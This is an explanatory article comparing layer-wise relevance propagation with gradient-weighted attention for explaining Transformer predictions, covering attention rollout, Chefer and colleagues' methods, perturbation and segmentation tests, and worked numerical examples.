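# Is layer-wise relevance propagation needed to explain Transformer predictions, or is gradient-weighted attention enough?

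## What do attention, gradients and relevance propagation each say about a prediction?

A Transformer is a neural network that processes text or images as a sequence of small pieces. When it labels a film review as positive, one may want to know which words led to that label. Several methods estimate this by combining the network's attention maps, which are tables of weights it computes as it runs, into one score per piece of input. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, added layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to this approach. LRP is a family of rules that pass a network's output score backward layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. Within months, the same three researchers replaced LRP with the plain attention weights in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder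 Transformers* (2021). They found almost no loss of performance in their tests and called LRP "unnecessary, even for pure self-attention architectures". Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), including Wolf, then carried LRP through the whole network to the input in *XAI for Transformers*, without combining any attention maps, and reported better scores than the LRP-free method.

### Attention, heads and skip connections

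A Transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words in text and patches of the picture in the Vision Transformer (ViT), an image classifier. The ViT version that Chefer and colleagues used has patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The network holds one vector of numbers for each token, and every layer replaces these vectors with new ones. Classifiers usually add a classification token (CLS), which doesn't stand for any word or patch. The last step of the classification uses only the CLS vector, so explaining the result requires tracing how information from the other tokens got into that vector.

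It gets there through attention. From each token's vector an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the vector with three matrices that the network learned in training. Comparing the query of one token with the key of another gives a matching score. If the rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, the layer computes

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV,$$

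where $d$ is the length of a query vector. The softmax turns each row of matching scores into positive weights that add up to one. Row $i$ of the attention map $A$ therefore gives the proportions in which token $i$ draws on every token in the sequence, and row $i$ of the output $O$ is the average of the value vectors in those proportions. When the weight in row $i$, column $j$ is large, researchers say that token $i$ "attends to" token $j$.

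A layer does this several times in parallel with different learned matrices. Each copy is called a head. The layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by one more matrix. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small Transformer with 6 layers and 8 heads per layer, which produced 48 attention maps for each sentence. To get one score per word, we have to merge these maps, and the methods in dispute differ mainly in how they merge the heads.

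Each attention block also has a skip connection, which adds the block's input to its output, so attention adds to a token's existing vector rather than replacing it. The feed-forward block that follows, a small network that processes each token separately, has a skip connection too.

*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (Karim and Wildes, 2023) distinguishes two uses of attention. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence. In co-attention, which the paper calls cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, as when the words of a question attend to regions of a photograph. ViT and the text model BERT contain only self-attention.

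### Why an attention map alone is a poor attribution

An attribution gives each input token or image patch a score for how much it contributed to a given output. The scores can be positive or negative. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network that predicted low strength for a sample of concrete. According to the attribution, the sample's low cement content and below-average age lowered the prediction, while its high quantity of blast furnace slag raised it.

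The attention map $A$ is only one factor in a head's output, $O = AV$. A token with a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero, and the map does not show this. Many people have still used the CLS row of the last attention map as an attribution, since it already holds one weight per token. Chefer and colleagues call it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention scores.

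Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. In the first layer, a weight on the third position is a weight on the third word. By the sixth layer, the vector at that position contains information from the whole sentence, so the weight no longer corresponds to any particular word. Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a network that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets …", with 96% accuracy. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, a procedure they call blank-out. Then, over 2,000 sentences, they compared the blank-out ranking of words with the CLS attention ranking. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, about zero or slightly negative in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last, and it varied widely from sentence to sentence.

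Abnar's (2020) blog post on the same work, *attention flow*, examines attention within one sentence. The last layer's CLS weights are nearly uniform over "the key to the cabinets". But in layer 1 the verb position attends mostly to "key", and in layer 3 CLS attends mostly to the verb position. The information about "key" reached CLS in these two steps, so neither layer's attention map shows the whole route.

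An attention map is also the same for every class, because the network computes it before any class score. For a photograph of a dog next to a cat, the same map is supposed to explain both "dog" and "cat". Since attention weights are never negative, they cannot mark a patch as evidence against a class.

### What a gradient adds

One can bring the class in with a gradient. Let $y_t$ be the network's score for class $t$. The gradient of that score with respect to an attention map is

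$$\nabla A = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A},$$

a table of the same size as $A$. Each entry is the rate at which $y_t$ would rise if one could increase that single attention weight a little and leave the other weights in the map alone. A negative entry means that more attention there would lower the score, and another class gives another table. Suppose two heads both put a weight of 0.5 on the same word, and the gradient is 2 in one head and 0 in the other. The plain maps make the heads look equally important, but a small change in the second head's weight would not move the class score at all. Both methods of Chefer and colleagues use $\nabla A$ in this way, to weight the heads before averaging them.

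Still, a gradient measures sensitivity, and that is different from contribution. Imagine a formula for house prices that adds 20,000 for a swimming pool. The gradient with respect to the pool is 20,000 for every house, including houses without one, where the pool contributed nothing to the price. Gradient × Input corrects for this by multiplying each input value by its derivative:

$$R(x_i) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

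where $f$ is the output one wants to explain. The house without a pool now gets a score of zero for it. A token is a whole vector of inputs, so its score is the sum of these products over the vector.

The gradient can be erratic in deep networks. Samek and colleagues fed an image classifier consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score did. An attribution that uses such a gradient is noisy too, which is one argument for distributing the score by another method.

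### What relevance propagation does

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP for image classifiers that predate the Transformer. The procedure starts from the output score $f(x)$, which counts as the relevance of the output neuron. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them sent up. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ik}$ to neuron $k$, it sends up $a_i w_{ik}$, and so it receives

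$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, R_k.$$

A neuron that feeds several others adds up what it receives from each. Repeating the step layer by layer gives every input a score.

If a neuron has two inputs with activations 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −2, the inputs contribute 6 and −2, which total 4. If a relevance of 10 arrives from the layers above, the first input receives 6/4 × 10 = 15 and the second receives −2/4 × 10 = −5. The two scores add up to the 10 that arrived, and the second is negative because that input's contribution partly cancelled the first.

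Conservation means that the relevance entering each layer equals the relevance leaving it. Samek and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, by which the current into a junction equals the current out. If conservation holds at every layer, the input scores add up to $f(x)$, and each can be read as a share of the prediction. In practice, some relevance is lost because most neurons also add a constant, called a bias term, to the signals from their inputs, and any relevance assigned to the bias does not reach the input.

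Conservation guarantees less than it may seem to, as Bach and colleagues point out. In the example above, one could ignore the signs and divide the 10 in proportion to size, giving 6/8 × 10 = 7.5 to the first input and 2/8 × 10 = 2.5 to the second. The total is still 10, but an input that pulled the neuron down now counts as support. For this reason, Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that quite different rules can meet, rather than as a single algorithm. Different papers may therefore use "LRP" for methods that compute different things, which matters for the debate over Transformers.

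The basic rule can also produce very large scores when the inputs' contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight were −5.9, the inputs would contribute 6 and −5.9, a total of only 0.1, and the same relevance of 10 would split into 600 and −590. These scores still conserve relevance, but they are far too large to mean much. The version of the rule in *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models* (2024) has a small constant ε in the denominator, which shrinks such scores but loses some relevance.

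The basic LRP rule covers layers that multiply their inputs by fixed weights. Attention instead multiplies $A$ by $V$, which both depend on the input, so applying LRP to a Transformer requires a further choice. Researchers have handled this product in different ways, and they are still extending LRP to new kinds of network. For example, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a method that follows the graph of operations that software such as PyTorch keeps for computing gradients. If we treat $A$ as an input to the product and pass relevance to it, every entry of $A$ receives an LRP score. These scores form the attention relevance, $R^A$, which Chefer and colleagues use in place of the attention weights in their first method.

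### Attention rollout

$\nabla A$ and $R^A$ each describe a single layer, so neither shows the two-step route from "key" to CLS. To capture such routes, Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which multiplies the attention maps of successive layers.

They start from the skip connection. Leaving out everything else in the block, the new vectors are the old ones plus the attention-weighted mixture of the old ones, $V_{l+1} = V_l + A_l V_l = (A_l + I)V_l$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. They average $A_l$ over the heads to get $\bar A_l$, halve the sum so that each row again adds up to one, and multiply from the last layer $L$ down to the first:

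$$\hat A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar A_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A_L \, \hat A_{L-1} \cdots \hat A_1.$$

Chefer and colleagues write the same formula without the halving, which multiplies all the scores by one common factor and leaves their order alone.

A network with two layers and three tokens (CLS, "key" and the verb position) can show the effect, with some weights set to zero to keep the arithmetic easy. In layer 1, the verb position puts 0.8 of its attention on "key" and 0.2 on itself, while CLS attends only to itself. In layer 2, CLS puts 0.8 on the verb position, 0.2 on itself and nothing on "key". Judged by the layer 2 attention map alone, "key" did not matter. Rollout averages each map with the identity matrix, so the steps from CLS to the verb position and from the verb position to "key" each have weight 0.4. Their product gives "key" a rollout score of 0.16. In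 a larger network, many such routes join the same two tokens, and the matrix product adds them up.

Rollout did much better than raw attention on the verb task, raising the last-layer correlation with blank-out from 0.29 to 0.71. The correlation with input gradients rose less, from 0.46 to 0.54. On DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT already trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, which is too low to be useful for either method. Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow. It did about as well as rollout or slightly better, but Chefer and colleagues found it too slow for large tests.

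Rollout assumes that information from different tokens combines linearly, in proportion to the attention weights. Its formula omits the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the result as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the network's vectors evolve. Abnar's post gives an example where the method fails. BERT filled the gap in "Mary convinced John of … love" with "her", but rollout put more weight on "John" than on "Mary".

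Rollout is also not class-specific, because it uses only attention weights. It is still in use, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to ViT and states this limitation. Abnar and Zuidema suggested at the end of their paper that a gradient-based method could adjust the attention weights before they are combined. Chefer and colleagues did roughly that in two methods. For self-attention, both keep rollout's identity matrix and multiplication across layers but replace the plain average over heads with a weighted one.

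### How a perturbation test works

Researchers test attributions indirectly, by removing parts of the input in the order the attribution gives and observing how the network's output changes. Checking an attribution directly against the right answer would require someone who already understood how the network decides, as Samek and colleagues note.

Positive perturbation removes the most relevant tokens first, so accuracy should drop quickly if the attribution is good. Negative perturbation removes the least relevant tokens first, so accuracy should stay high for as long as possible. Each test is summarized by the area under the curve (AUC) of accuracy plotted against the share of tokens removed. A good attribution has a low AUC in positive perturbation and a high AUC in negative perturbation.

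Suppose a classifier correctly calls the four-token review "a superb little film" positive, and calls it negative as soon as "superb" is gone. An attribution that ranks "superb" first fails the classifier at the first removal in the positive test. In the negative test the same attribution takes out the other three words first, and the classifier stays right until nothing is left. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and joining the points with straight lines, gives these areas:

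| Rank of "superb" in the attribution | Positive AUC (low is good) | Negative AUC (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Second | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Last | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The two columns mirror each other only because a single word determines the answer in this case. If either of two words were enough on its own, the answer in the positive test would change only after both were removed, and a different attribution could score best on each test.

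Chefer and colleagues tested ViT on the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is the right one. Raw attention had an AUC of 23.99% in positive perturbation and 45.55% in negative perturbation. Rollout did better on both, with 20.05% and 53.1%. They ran the test once explaining the class the network predicted and once explaining the true class. Methods that take account of the class can score better when given the true one, but raw attention and rollout score the same either way.

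Perturbation tests vary from paper to paper. An early version, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), replaced small square regions of an image with random values and compared each method with a random order of removal. Some researchers track the class score instead of accuracy and report the area over the curve, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines as the average drop in score across the removal steps. A larger area is better in positive perturbation. When the model takes both an image and a question, as in the 2021 tests by Chefer and colleagues, removing every image token still leaves the question, so accuracy never reaches zero.

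Every variant of this removal test uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or shrinking them all towards zero without changing their order, leaves the AUC unchanged. Conservation, the property around which Bach and colleagues built LRP, constrains the sum of the scores, so it can improve a method's AUC only if it also changes the order of the tokens.

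## How did relevance propagation come to be used to weight attention heads?

In attention rollout, Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads of each layer "for simplicity", which can hide the tokens that matter to a prediction. Suppose a layer has eight heads and the label depends on only one of them, which puts 0.8 of its attention on "superb" and nothing on the full stop. The other seven each put 0.02 on "superb" and 0.5 on the full stop. The averaged map gives "superb" a weight of about 0.12 and the full stop about 0.44. To avoid this, we need a measure of how much each head contributed to the prediction.

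### Scoring the heads of a translation model

LRP was first used to weight attention heads in machine translation. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied a translation model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, which had 6 layers of 8 heads. They started from the score of the model's top-ranked next word in the translation and passed relevance back to the outputs of the heads in the layer they were studying. For each head, they summed the relevance of its neurons, divided by the layer's total, and averaged this share over many sentences. They wanted to compare heads, so they did not pass relevance on to the input words. Each head got one score for the whole model, which cannot explain any single prediction.

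In each layer, a few heads had far more relevance than the rest. Many of these had a recognizable role, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. The LRP ranking mostly agreed with a simpler measure, the average size of a head's largest attention weight. The exception was a head in the first layer that attended to rare words. LRP ranked it first in its layer in every trained model, although its largest attention weight was usually low. On film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that had a word outside the 500 most common.

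Voita and colleagues then checked the ranking by removing heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty that pushed the gates towards zero. With 10 of the 48 encoder heads left, an English–Russian model stayed within 0.15 points of its original BLEU score of 29.6 (BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100). On subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points. The heads with recognizable roles were removed last, which supports the LRP ranking. Chefer and colleagues later described the LRP scores as a way to prune heads, but Voita and colleagues used the gates for pruning, not LRP.

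One can also score heads without LRP. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used the gradient of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \text{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \text{Att}_h(x)} \right|,$$

where $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ for input $x$. This is Gradient × Input applied to a head's output, with the loss in place of a class score and the sign removed. In a translation model with 96 encoder heads, taking out a single head changed the BLEU score significantly in only 8 cases, and in half of those the score went up. When Michel and colleagues removed heads in order of increasing $I_h$, they could drop 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable harm.

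*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) scored individual attention weights. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, averaged as the attention map is scaled from zero to its actual values, and the scores also worked well for pruning heads. Such gradient scores are still used for pruning, though according to *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), removing a head immediately makes them outdated because the gradients of the remaining heads shift. The finding that heads differ in importance was therefore a reason to weight them, but it did not favour LRP over gradients.

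### The "partial LRP" baseline

Chefer and colleagues turned the procedure of Voita and colleagues into an attribution method, which they called partial LRP, to compare their own method with earlier uses of LRP. Partial LRP propagates relevance from the class score only as far as the last attention map. It then averages the relevance over the heads and takes the CLS row, which gives one score per token. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) defines partial LRP in the same way.

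Partial LRP is based on the method of Voita and colleagues but differs from it quite a lot. They computed one score per head in every encoder layer, while partial LRP scores each entry of the attention map in the last layer only. Like raw attention, it therefore misses information that reached CLS through another position. A poor result for partial LRP is not evidence against the ranking of heads in the 2019 paper.

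### Keeping only the positive contributions

In a later paper, Chefer and colleagues named their method Transformer attribution. It assigns a relevance of 1 to the output for the class being explained and 0 to all other outputs, then passes this relevance back through the network.

Many older image classifiers use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For such networks, a common version of LRP considers only positive activations and positive weights. Transformers usually have a different function, GELU, which lets some negative values through. A negative activation multiplied by a negative weight raises the neuron's value, and the older rule would miss that. Chefer and colleagues therefore look at the sign of the product:

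$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_{h:\, a_h w_{hk} \ge 0} a_h w_{hk}} \, R_k \quad \text{if } a_i w_{ik} \ge 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a neuron receives activations of 2, −1 and 1 through weights of 3, −2 and −2, so its inputs contribute 6, 2 and −2. If the neuron has a relevance of 10 to distribute, the older rule gives all of it to the first input. The new rule gives 7.5 to the first, 2.5 to the second and nothing to the third. The basic LRP rule would give the third input −3.3, so the new rule discards the information that this input contributed negatively.

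This choice had a precedent. Two months earlier, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, had carried LRP all the way to the input words with a rule that also kept only positive contributions. They had tried weighting negative contributions equally, but the heatmaps did not look reasonable to them. Chefer and colleagues did not test this version of LRP.

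### Repairing multiplication and addition

The rule above covers layers with fixed weights. When attention multiplies $A$ by $V$, or a skip connection adds two vectors, relevance has to go to both operands. For an element $x_j$ of either operand, Chefer and colleagues compute

$$R_j = \sum_i x_j \, \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial x_j} \, \frac{R_i}{L_i},$$

where $L_i$ is an element of the result and $R_i$ is its relevance. For a layer with fixed weights, this formula gives the basic LRP rule again.

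The formula doubles the total relevance when it passes through a multiplication of attention weights and values. Suppose one element of a head's output is $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$, where the two attention weights are 0.5 and the values are 6 and 2. The two terms, 3 and 1, make up 75% and 25% of the result. If a relevance of 1 arrives, the formula gives 0.75 and 0.25 to the attention weights. It also gives 0.75 and 0.25 to the values, because each term is the product of a weight and a value and counts in full for both, so the total is now 2. Chefer and colleagues prove that this happens for any matrix product, so relevance would double at every such multiplication on the way down.

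Propagating relevance through an addition preserves the total, but the individual scores can become very large. Chefer and colleagues give an example in which one operand contains $e^a$ and the other $1 - e^a$, for a large $a$. The operands sum to 1, so the formula splits a relevance of 1 into $e^a$ for the first and $1 - e^a$ for the second. For $a = 10$, these scores are about 22,026 and −22,025. The same problem occurs in the basic rule when inputs nearly cancel, and it can arise at any skip connection where a block's output largely cancels its input.

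Chefer and colleagues correct both problems with one normalization. Let $S$ be the relevance that arrives, and let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the sums of the scores that the formula gives to the operands $u$ and $v$. The corrected scores for $u$ are

$$\bar R^u = R^u \cdot \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|} \cdot \frac{S}{S_u},$$

and those for $v$ follow by exchanging the letters. The first fraction sets the share of $S$ that $u$ should have, and the second rescales the scores of $u$ so that they add up to that share. For a matrix product, $S_u$ and $S_v$ both equal $S$, so the correction simply halves every score. In the skip-connection example, the scores of 22,026 and −22,025 become about 0.50001 and 0.49999.

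A second proof shows that the corrected scores conserve relevance and that each operand's total lies between zero and $S$. But in the example, the second operand almost cancelled the first and still gets a positive share of nearly the same size. The proof also limits only the totals, so single scores can still be very large. Suppose the operands have two elements each, with $u = (e^a, 1 - e^a)$ and $v = (1 - e^a, e^a)$, and each position receives a relevance of 1. Each operand's scores then add up to 1, so the correction multiplies them by 1 and leaves the 22,026 unchanged. Chefer and colleagues do not report how close trained networks come to this case.

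### From relevance to a score per token

After these steps, every attention map in the network has a table of relevance scores, $R^A$. In each block $b$, Transformer attribution multiplies this table element by element with the gradient of the class score, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads ($\mathbb{E}_h$) and adds the identity matrix for the skip connection:

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\left[\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{A^{(b)}}\right)^+\right].$$

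Suppose a layer has two heads, and the entry linking CLS to "superb" has relevance 0.3 in one head and 0.1 in the other. The gradients are 2 and −1, so the products are 0.6 and −0.1. The negative product is set to zero, and the average is 0.3. If more attention to "superb" in a head would lower the class score, that head adds nothing, but it also doesn't subtract from the other head's contribution.

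The method then multiplies the blocks' tables as rollout does, from the block nearest the output (number 1) to the block nearest the input (number $B$):

$$C = \bar A^{(1)} \cdot \bar A^{(2)} \cdots \bar A^{(B)}.$$

The CLS row of $C$ contains the attribution scores. For an image, the method drops the CLS token's own entry, arranges the remaining scores in the patch grid, and upsamples the grid to the image's size.

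This last stage multiplies relevance by gradients and drops the negative products, so it loses the conservation that the normalization restored, and the final scores no longer add up to the initial relevance of 1. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) keeps this combination of weighted relevance and rollout but applies it only to heads identified as important.

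### Results on images

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ViT-Base, using the perturbation tests on ImageNet and a segmentation test. One baseline was Grad-CAM, a method for older image classifiers that weights the channels of a late layer by their gradients. They adapted it to ViT by treating the heads of the last attention layer as channels. Another baseline was ordinary LRP, run all the way to the input image without their new rule or normalization.

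The segmentation test compared the area highlighted by each attribution with outlines that people had drawn around the object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels correctly classified as object or background, and mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the overlap of the two areas by their combined area. Both require a cut-off score above which a pixel counts as highlighted, which Chefer and colleagues set at the mean score of each attribution. Mean average precision (mAP) needs no cut-off. All figures are percentages, and the perturbation results are for the class the network predicted.

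| Method | Negative AUC (high is good) | Positive AUC (low is good) | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 23.99 | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 53.1 | 20.05 | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 34.06 | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| LRP to the input | 43.49 | 41.94 | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 19.64 | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
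| Transformer attribution | 54.16 | 17.03 | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

Transformer attribution had the best result in every column. Chefer and colleagues say it led the perturbation tests by a large margin. That description fits positive perturbation, where it beat rollout by 3 points and partial LRP by 2.6, but in negative perturbation it beat rollout by only about 1 point.

Ordinary LRP ranked the patches hardly better than chance. Removing patches in random order would, on average, give the same AUC for positive and negative perturbation, and for LRP the two values differ by only 1.55 points. It is hard to say what this means for LRP in general, since Chefer and colleagues had just argued that the ordinary rules break down in Transformers. They did not report results for running their corrected rules all the way to the input without gradients or rollout, and later LRP rules treat attention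 differently from both sets.

The tests also point to the gradient, rather than relevance propagation, as the likelier source of the class-specific information. When Chefer and colleagues explained the true class instead of the predicted one, Transformer attribution improved to 55.04 in negative and 16.04 in positive perturbation, while the scores for ordinary and partial LRP changed by no more than 0.01 points. Both forms of LRP start from the output of the chosen class, as Transformer attribution does, but they produced nearly the same map for any class. In photographs with two objects, only the methods that use gradients, Transformer attribution and Grad-CAM, gave clearly different maps for the two.

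The segmentation scores warrant more caution because they measure whether an attribution covers the object. A classifier may recognize a ship partly by the water around it, and an attribution that correctly highlights the water would lose points. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree on whether an explanation should cover the whole object or only the few places that determined the label.

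### Results on film reviews

For text, Chefer and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to label film reviews from the ERASER benchmark as positive or negative. In ERASER, people have marked the passages that justify each label. The researchers compared these passages with the 10 highest-scoring tokens of each attribution, then the 20 highest, and so on up to 80. They measured the match with token-F1, which is high only if the chosen tokens lie mostly within the marked passages and cover much of them. Transformer attribution scored higher than all the baselines at every number of tokens.

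The comparison scores methods on agreement with human readers, which can differ from agreement with the network. Annotators marked whole sentences, which often contain both positive and negative words. Partial LRP tends to highlight both kinds, and Chefer and colleagues note that this gives it an advantage in the test. They also found that BERT splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and that the two parts support opposite labels. An attribution that shows this correctly does not score higher for it if the annotator marked the whole word.

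### What the ablation left out

An ablation removes one component of a method to see how much it contributes. Chefer and colleagues tried three reduced versions of Transformer attribution:

| Version | Negative AUC | Positive AUC | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 54.16 | 17.03 | 61.95 |
| Attention map in place of the gradient | 52.88 | 18.23 | 59.88 |
| Only the block nearest the output | 52.43 | 18.01 | 59.93 |
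| Only a block near the input | 37.42 | 27.33 | 39.06 |

The version with a single block near the output does almost as well as the complete method, so rollout contributes only moderately to the result. The single-block version also beats raw attention, partial LRP and Grad-CAM, which all use the same block. Chefer and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes mostly from combining their relevance scores with gradients.

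That conclusion concerns the combination, and the ablation tests only one half of it. In the second row of the table, LRP remains and the gradient goes, at a cost of 1.28 points in negative and 1.20 in positive perturbation. No row keeps the gradient and removes LRP. If one adds rollout, which uses neither, the results form a square with one corner missing:

| | Without LRP | With LRP |
|---|---|---|
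| **Without the gradient** | 53.1 negative, 20.05 positive | 52.88 negative, 18.23 positive |
| **With the gradient** | no result | 54.16 negative, 17.03 positive |

The top row shows that LRP helps somewhat without the gradient. Adding it to rollout improves positive perturbation by 1.82 points and raises mIoU from 55.42 to 59.88, though negative perturbation gets slightly worse. This gain may not carry over to the bottom row. LRP and the gradient are both computed backward from the same class score, so they may mark many of the same heads as important, and adding one to the other would then help little.

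Grad-CAM is the closest available comparison, since it combines attention with gradients and uses no LRP. It scores 34.06 in positive perturbation, far worse than the 18.01 of Transformer attribution restricted to the same block. However, Grad-CAM gives each head a single weight, while Transformer attribution weights every entry of the attention map separately, so the difference could come from that rather than from LRP. The experiments therefore showed that Transformer attribution worked better than its rivals, but not that it needed LRP. In their next paper, Chefer and colleagues weighted each entry by its gradient without using LRP.

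## What changes when attention weights replace relevance scores?

Chefer and colleagues wrote their second paper mainly to explain models that connect images with text, which their first method, Transformer attribution, could not handle. They also removed LRP to offer "a simple and quick solution", according to their notes on the first method's code (reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Transformer-Explainability*).

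Gradient-weighted attention is a descriptive name for the second method. Other papers call it GAE, after the title *Generic Attention-model Explainability*, and *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) lists it as Grad×AttnRoll. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Chefer and Wolf, later took up LRP again in another form in *Revisiting LRP*.

### A difference of one symbol

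In each layer, gradient-weighted attention multiplies every attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\right].$$

It then combines the layers with a running table $R$. Row $i$ of $R$ records how much of each input token has reached position $i$ so far. Before the first layer every position contains only its own token, so $R$ starts as the identity matrix. Going from the input towards the output, each layer updates it:

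$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R.$$

As in rollout, the first term represents the skip connection, and the product in the second term tracks information that passed through other positions in earlier layers.

This looks different from the matrix product in Transformer attribution, but it is the same calculation. Since $R + \bar A R = (I + \bar A)R$, every update multiplies the table by $I + \bar A$. Numbering the layers from the input, the final table is

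$$R = (I + \bar A_L)(I + \bar A_{L-1}) \cdots (I + \bar A_1).$$

Transformer attribution and gradient-weighted attention multiply the same kind of matrices in the same order and read the scores from the CLS row. The first paper includes the identity matrix in the definition of $\bar A$ and the second adds it separately, but this is only a difference in notation.

On a pure self-attention model such as ViT or BERT, only the weighting of the heads is left to compare:

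| Method | Weighted attention map of a layer |
|---|---|
| Transformer attribution | $\mathbb{E}_h[(\nabla A \odot R^A)^+]$ |
| Gradient-weighted attention | $\mathbb{E}_h[(\nabla A \odot A)^+]$ |

The only change in the formula is that $A$ replaces $R^A$. This makes the comparison unusually clean, since competing attribution methods often differ in several ways at once. If the two methods rank the tokens of a sentence differently, the difference must come from the attention relevance.

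Replacing relevance scores with attention weights also changes which entries the clamp removes when it sets negative products to zero. Attention weights are never negative, so in gradient-weighted attention the clamp removes exactly the entries with negative gradients, where more attention would lower the class score. Relevance scores can be negative, because the LRP rule for multiplying $A$ by $V$ keeps both signs. If an entry's relevance and gradient are both negative, their product is positive and counts as support for the class.

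### An example with two heads

Replacing relevance scores with attention weights can reverse a ranking, as this small example with invented numbers shows. CLS attends to two tokens, *a* and *b*, through two heads in a single layer.

| | Head 1, *a* | Head 1, *b* | Head 2, *a* | Head 2, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention $A$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Gradient $\nabla A$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
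| Attention relevance $R^A$ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| $\nabla A \odot A$ | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.28 |
| $\nabla A \odot R^A$ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.22 |

Gradient-weighted attention sets the −0.28 to zero before averaging. Token *a* gets (0.08 + 0.18)/2 = 0.13 and token *b* gets (0.10 + 0)/2 = 0.05, so *a* ranks first. Transformer attribution gives *a* (0.01 + 0.03)/2 = 0.02 and *b* (0.15 + 0)/2 = 0.075, so *b* ranks first.

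The reversal has two causes. In head 1, *b* has a fifth of the attention but three quarters of the relevance. Most of *a*'s score came from head 2, where *a* has an attention weight of 0.3 but a relevance of only 0.05. The large relevance of *b* in head 2 makes no difference, because the gradient there is negative and the clamp removes the entry in both methods.

In a perturbation test, one method would remove *a* first and the other would remove *b* first. We can't tell from this example which order is better, because it has no network whose prediction we could check after removing a token.

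### When the ranking stays the same

Suppose a network has one attention layer, and in every head the relevance is the attention map times the same positive number $c$, so that $R^A = cA$. Then, for every token except CLS, the Transformer attribution score is $c$ times the gradient-weighted attention score. The identity matrix adds 1 to the score of CLS for itself, but neither method uses that score in the ranking. Both methods therefore rank the other tokens in the same order and have the same AUC.

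These conditions are stricter than necessary, because different scores can still produce the same token ranking. But if any condition fails, the rankings may differ.

The factor may differ between heads. In the same example, if $R^A$ equals $A$ in head 1 and $0.1A$ in head 2, token *a* now gets (0.08 + 0.018)/2 = 0.049 and *b* gets 0.05. Token *b* moves narrowly ahead even though each head's relevance is proportional to its attention. With these numbers, *b* ranks above *a* whenever the factor for head 1 is more than nine times the factor for head 2.

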